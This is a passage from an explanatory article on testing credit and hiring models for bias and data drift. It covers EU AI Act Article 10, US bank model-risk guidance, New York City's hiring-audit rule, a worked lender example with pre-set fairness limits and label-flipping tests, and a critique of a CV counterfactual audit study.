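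People missing from the incoming data may be especially hard to notice. When Rabanser and colleagues removed between 10% and 100% of the images in one class, their best method detected the change in only 40% of tests with 1,000 images and 70% of tests with 10,000.

The lender can run such a test on its own past applications. For example, in the data for a month with 500 applicants, 60 of them born abroad, it could replace half of those 60 with randomly chosen applicants born in the country. The stability index for country of birth would again be only 0.046, so a monitor with the usual cut-off would miss the change. A simple count would detect it, because 30 applicants born abroad is about four standard deviations below the expected 60. The lender should repeat the test with smaller changes and with unaltered months. It should then run a final test in which it leaves the applications unchanged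 and turns some repayments into defaults. In that test, the monitor that tracks outcomes should raise an alarm and the input monitor should not.

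## How do the results decide whether a model is used?

Once the lender has its test results, someone has to decide whether to use the model, and for which applicants. Official rules mostly list what an organisation should examine, and let the organisation choose the tests and decide how large a gap to accept.

### What European law asks for

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those that evaluate job candidates. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must look for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That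 phrase describes feedback loops like the one in predictive policing. Providers must also take steps against the biases they find, and must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance.

Article 10 in effect requires a provider to compare its data with the people on whom it will use the system, because it can't otherwise show that the data are representative. The article doesn't name a reference population, a measure or a minimum score. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, to the extent that its purpose requires. An employer could show this by testing a model trained in one country on applicants from another. Article 10 allows such tests but doesn't require them, and it doesn't mention testing on later data or deliberately adding bias to the data.

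These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help providers comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The amendment also widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin or health, to detect bias. Article 10 previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, without obliging them to test for bias. They may process sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must control and document access to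 the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The limits on sharing and keeping the data make a test harder to check and repeat. An outside reviewer apparently can't see the sensitive attributes, so the lender would have to run the reviewer's code itself and share only the totals. If the lender deletes the attributes after correcting a bias, it has to collect them again for the next test. The condition about synthetic data should be easier to meet, because synthetic data can show how a bias would affect a model but not whether the real records contain it.

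### Guidance that nobody has to follow

NIST's guidance on bias, by Schwartz and colleagues, discusses missing groups and misleading labels, but it is voluntary and doesn't require any of the three kinds of test. A 2021 document from the standards body ISO, as Ceccon and colleagues summarise it, defines data biases as properties of data that, if unaddressed, lead a system to perform better or worse for different groups. To rule out bias under that definition, an analyst has to measure how well a model performs for each group, not just count the people in it. The engineering association IEEE also has a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024.

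The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April 2026, replaced a 2011 framework for US banks. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

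The guidance suggests testing a model on data from a period it wasn't trained on (out-of-time testing) and critically assessing the data's quality and relevance. It doesn't mention bias injection. Its chapters on testing, validation and governance don't mention differences between groups, probably because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly refuses creditworthy people born abroad costs a bank some interest, but most of the harm falls on the applicants.

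The guidance is more helpful on how to organise a decision. It recommends examining a model throughout its life, using reviewers with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force changes. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

### A binding audit with no pass mark

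Employers in New York City may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, and the employer publishes the results.

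The impact ratio uses the same selection rates as the demographic parity gap, so it doesn't measure whether the rejected people were qualified. The audit normally covers the tool's past decisions about real candidates, not its training data. An employer may use other test data only if there aren't enough past decisions for a statistically significant result.

In one of the rule's examples, a tool screens 2,571 candidates and selects 52.2% of White men and 41.2% of Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. This is the only ratio in the example below 0.80, the level that US employment guidelines use as a warning sign. But the example includes only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the published summary gives the group's size, its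 selection rate and the reason. Leaving out these ratios avoids false alarms, but it also means a tool could reject nearly everyone in such a group without affecting any published ratio.

The rule sets no minimum ratio, so it would not stop the employer from using the tool in its second example, where Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, based on 12 people. The 0.80 level isn't a firm legal limit either. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb", according to a summary on JD Supra. Its influence may also be weakening. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) mentions a federal memo from June 2026 that argued against enforcing disparate impact law, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group.

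An employer can rely on an audit that pools candidates from several employers if the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose nine employers each have 1,000 candidates from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the tool selects 40% of both. At a tenth employer of the same size, it selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B. The tenth employer's impact ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.95. Pooling different jobs could hide a gap in the same way. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass audits while discriminating by race and role, as Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

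Enforcement has been weak. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the responsible city agency to become more aggressive in general.

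| | Status in December 2026 | Comparison with a population | Tests across periods or sources | Bias injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Starts to apply in December 2027 | Required in effect | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| US bank guidance | Voluntary | Allowed | Suggested for periods, allowed for sources | Not mentioned |
| New York City hiring rule | Binding | Not required | Not required, even though audits are yearly | Not mentioned |

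### Limits before results

Suppose the lender has bought its rival and wants one model for all applicants. Before testing, the lender writes down which groups it will compare, which data and measures it will use, and what it will do about each result. Its main measure is the equal opportunity gap between borrowers born in the country and borrowers born abroad, with a limit of ten percentage points. No law sets this limit, so the lender has to justify it by its consequences. If 1,000 people born abroad who would repay apply each year, a ten-point gap means the model refuses 100 more of them than it would if it approved them at the same rate as people born in the country who would repay.

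The lender also decides in advance how to treat uncertainty. A model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap is below ten points and fails if the whole interval is above. Any other result is undecided. If the lender looked only at the estimate, a model could pass or fail by luck when a group had only 20 people. If the lender required proof that the gap was larger than zero before acting, it could pass almost any model by testing it on very few people.

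It then trains the model on loans through 2022 and tests it on loans from 2023. It also trains the model on loans through 2023 and tests it on loans from 2024. The invented results below cover three sources of applicants.

| Test data | Approved repayers born in the country | Approved repayers born abroad | Gap in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own branches, 2023 | 89% of 1,500 | 85% of 180 | 4 (−1 to 9) | Pass |
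| Own branches, 2024 | 88% of 1,600 | 85% of 200 | 3 (−2 to 8) | Pass |
| Rival's customers, 2024 | 86% of 900 | 66% of 150 | 20 (12 to 28) | Fail |
| Broker's website, 2024 | 85% of 120 | 75% of 20 | 10 (−10 to 30) | Undecided |

Combining the three sources for 2024 would have given a gap of 10 points, with an interval from 6 to 15. The lender would then have recorded the result as undecided for all applicants, although the model clearly passes for one set of applicants and clearly fails for another.

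The comparison with the population shows no serious problem. People born abroad make up 11% of the training records and 12% of applicants. The ratio of the two is 0.92, which is above the minimum of 0.8 that the lender had set.

Finally, the lender flips some of the training data's "repaid" labels for borrowers born abroad and recalculates the gap for the rival's customers on the unaltered test set, with ten seeds per dose. Flipping 5% of the labels widens the gap by two points (95% interval 0 to 4), and flipping 20% widens it by 11 (8 to 14).

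### A failed test is different from a vulnerable model

The 20-point gap shows how the model treats real borrowers. The model turned down about a third of the rival's foreign-born customers who had repaid their loans. Whatever caused the gap, the lender has a reason not to use the model on similar people.

The injection result shows only what would happen if a fifth of the labels were false. The model can learn a bias against people born abroad, presumably because the other features indicate who they are. This isn't evidence that the actual labels are false, and a model that the injection hardly affects may still have been trained on inaccurate data. The lender shouldn't reject a model for vulnerability alone, but it should check the labels more carefully than it would for a model that the injection didn't affect.

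Suppose it checks 100 recorded defaults from each group against the rival's cash ledger. It finds that 18 of the loans to people born abroad had in fact been repaid, compared with 3 of the loans to other people. The difference is more than three standard errors, so the rival's file does have label bias.

To estimate from the injection results how much these errors matter, the lender first has to convert the error rate into a dose. If the rival made 1,000 loans to people born abroad and recorded 200 as defaults, about 36 of those 200 had been repaid. The true number of repayers is therefore 836, and the file mislabels 4.3% of them. Allowing for the small sample of defaults, the dose is probably between 3% and 6%. The injected dose of 5% widened the gap by only two points. If correcting such errors narrows the gap about as much as adding them widens it, accurate labels would leave a gap of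 about 18 points. The lender should still correct the labels in both the training and test sets, but it has to look for another cause of the remaining gap.

### Independent review

Someone who didn't build the model then reviews the evidence. The reviewer reruns the tests from the saved data and code, confirms that the lender set its limits before seeing the results, and looks for tests that the developers ran but left out. The reviewer also proposes other explanations for the gap, such as that the rival may have counted loans as defaulted sooner. If the lender relabels the rival's loans using its own definition of default, retrains the model, and finds almost the same gap, the reviewer can rule out that explanation but still can't recommend the model for the rival's customers.

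The developers may argue at this point that the ten-point limit was too strict. They may be right, but the lender should record any change of limit as a new decision, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it. Otherwise a limit set in advance has no effect.

### Approve, restrict, collect, retrain or reject

The lender approves the model for applicants at its own branches. It doesn't use the model for the rival's former customers, and loan officers continue to decide their applications. It also collects more data from the broker's website.

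| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The gap is below the limit for all intended users | Approve, and set a date for the next test |
| The gap exceeds the limit for one source | Restrict the model to the other sources and look for the cause |
| The interval is too wide to decide | Collect more test data |
| An older model fails, but one trained on recent data passes | Retrain |
| Many recorded outcomes are wrong for one group | Correct the labels, then retrain and test again |
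| A freshly trained model still fails after the labels have been corrected | Find better features or reject the model |

Collecting enough data can take a long time. If the true gap for the broker's applicants is three points, the lender needs about 130 repayers born abroad to get an interval of seven points either way. It has 20 and must wait a year to learn the outcome of each new loan.

Restricting or rejecting a model also has a downside, because something else has to make the decisions instead. Loan officers, for example, may treat people born abroad worse than the model would. The lender can't settle this using past loans, because they include only people the officers approved. It could compare the officers' and the model's overall approval rates across all applications. But to find out how many creditworthy people each would turn down, it would have to give loans to a random sample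 of refused applicants.

The approval lists the events that require a new test:

- A year has passed since the last one.
- The lender has outcomes for 130 repayers born abroad from the broker's website.
- The lender changes its application form, its definition of default or the kind of loan it offers.
- A monitor of incoming data or outcomes raises an alarm.
- The lender retrains the model, even on similar data, because a different seed alone can change the gap.

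The bank guidance likewise recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original use.

### Two limits can disagree about the same model

The ratio of two groups' approval rates and the difference between them can give opposite answers about which model treats the groups more equally. If one model approves 90% of one group and 72% of another, the ratio is 0.80, which just meets the usual level for hiring, but the difference is 18 points. If a second model approves 5% and 3%, the ratio is only 0.60, but the difference is two points. The ratio suits an employer that selects few people, because a small difference can then cut a group's chances by nearly half. Where most people are approved, an employer or lender should also compare refusal rates. A model that refuses 1% of one group and 5% of another has an approval ratio of 0.96, although it refuses people in the second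 group five times as often.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) combines nine measures in one report. Six of the seven authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models wrote CVs for 100 candidates for each of five jobs, then produced nine variants of each CV with the same qualifications but different clues about sex, origin, age, place of residence, languages and disability. A matching model ranked the CVs, and the researchers compared each variant with the original. This tests how the model responds to altered applications without changing its training data.

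Every measure has a limit for "pass" and another for "investigate", and a result beyond the second limit is a "fail". The table shows four of the measures, using a shortlist of ten.

| Measure | Pass | Investigate | Range for the nine variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | Up to 0.02 | Up to 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.007 |
| Average change in rank, divided by ten | Up to 0.50 | Up to 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.53 |
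| Candidates who enter or leave the shortlist | Up to 5% | Up to 10% | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Shortlisted candidates who keep their place | At least 80% | At least 70% | 84% to 92% |

Of 90 results, 86 were passes, four were "investigate" and none were fails. The variant for older women with a disability passed on scores and shortlists, but got an "investigate" for its average change in rank, which was 0.53. Every variant changed at least two characteristics, so the researchers can't tell which characteristic caused the change in rank. The other three "investigate" results were about ranking quality. One of them was for the original CVs, so the added clues can't have caused it. Yashwant and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

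Some disagreement between the measures comes only from how the researchers set the limits. The five shortlists have 50 places in total. If 12 shortlisted candidates lost their places to others, 76% would keep theirs, which calls for an investigation. But only 24 of the 500 candidates, or 4.8%, would have entered or left a shortlist, which is a pass. With half as many candidates per job, the same 24 changes would be 9.6% of candidates.

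Eight of the nine measures could also miss the same problem, because the study ranks each variant only against CVs with the same variant. If the model deducted the same amount from every applicant with a disability, their order and shortlist would stay the same. Only the average change in score could reveal the deduction, which could move these applicants down many places when they compete with everyone else.

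The report combines all 90 results into a risk score, in which a fail counts three times as much as an "investigate". The score was 1.5%, and the study labels anything below 15% "low risk". A variant could fail all nine measures and the score would still be only 10% if everything else passed. Seven of the 90 results also compare the original CVs with themselves, so they can't fail. The lender should therefore base its decision on the worst result for any group of adequate size, rather than on an average.

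### Different limits for different readers

Yashwant and colleagues propose reporting each measure against two sets of limits, a strict one for researchers and a relaxed one for managers and lawyers who look only at the colour of the result. For a change in score, the strict limit is 2% and the relaxed limit is 4%. They want to avoid alarming a company's lawyer about a 1.2% deviation that can't be told apart from zero. To prevent abuse, they would always show both sets together, label them as policy choices and fix them before running the test. Their own results use only the strict limits.

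Their concern is reasonable, but a relaxed limit is a poor solution to it. Whether a deviation could be zero depends on its uncertainty, which a confidence interval would show a lawyer without a second limit. A 4% deviation measured on thousands of people may be real. The example also relaxes the only measure that could reveal an equal deduction from every member of a group. The people who decide whether to use the model may see only the relaxed result.

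Having two sets of limits also tempts developers to adjust them until they get the colours they want. Yashwant and colleagues call this threshold-shopping. Their remedy is to fix the limits first and report one run with a single configuration and seed. That prevents developers from picking the best run, but that one seed could give unusual results. The lender would do better to fix the number of seeds in advance and report the results from all of them.

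Selective reporting can make the gap look much smaller than it is. Suppose the true gap averages ten points across seeds, with a standard deviation of three. If the developers train ten models and report only the smallest gap, they will report about 5.4 points on average. They may reasonably choose that model for use, but they have to measure its gap again on people whose data they didn't use to choose it.

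### What goes into the record

Dataset documentation lets a later reviewer check these choices. The best-known form is the datasheet, a set of questions about why and how someone assembled a dataset. A model card does the same for a finished model and reports how well it works for different groups. According to Ceccon and colleagues, most prominent frameworks for documenting data are qualitative, so they propose adding numbers such as their Data Bias Profile. Yashwant and colleagues point out that such documents complement a quantitative audit but can't replace one.

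Article 10 effectively lists some of what the record should contain: where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what the developers assume the data measure, and which gaps they found. The lender's record would state that the two firms defined default differently, that people born abroad make up 11% of the file, and that the rival's ledger contradicts some recorded defaults. It would also include the population used for comparison, the injected doses, the number of seeds, and every result, including failures. The amended AI Act lets smaller companies provide some technical documentation in simplified form.

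The bank guidance also suggests tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions. If a manager overrules the reviewer and uses the model for the rival's customers, the record should show who did so and why.

### When tests have changed a decision

*Gender Shades* audited three companies' commercial face classifiers and found high error rates for darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' products again. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for this group. Yashwant and colleagues cite this work as evidence that independent audits change how vendors behave. Five companies are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the difference between the two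 groups suggests that being named in the audit mattered.

Amazon dropped an experimental recruiting tool that had shown bias against women. Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that the tool had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, to mark down those that included the word "women's". Amazon edited the program to treat such words neutrally, but the people Reuters interviewed said the tool might still discriminate in other ways. Amazon later disbanded the team. The tool also recommended unqualified candidates, so bias may not have been the only reason for dropping it.

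No one knows how often audits lead an organisation to change or abandon a model. It can't be calculated from New York's published audits, because an employer has to publish a summary only if it uses the tool. An employer that sees a bad result and drops the tool before using it can keep the audit private. Employers that do publish don't have to report what they changed in response.
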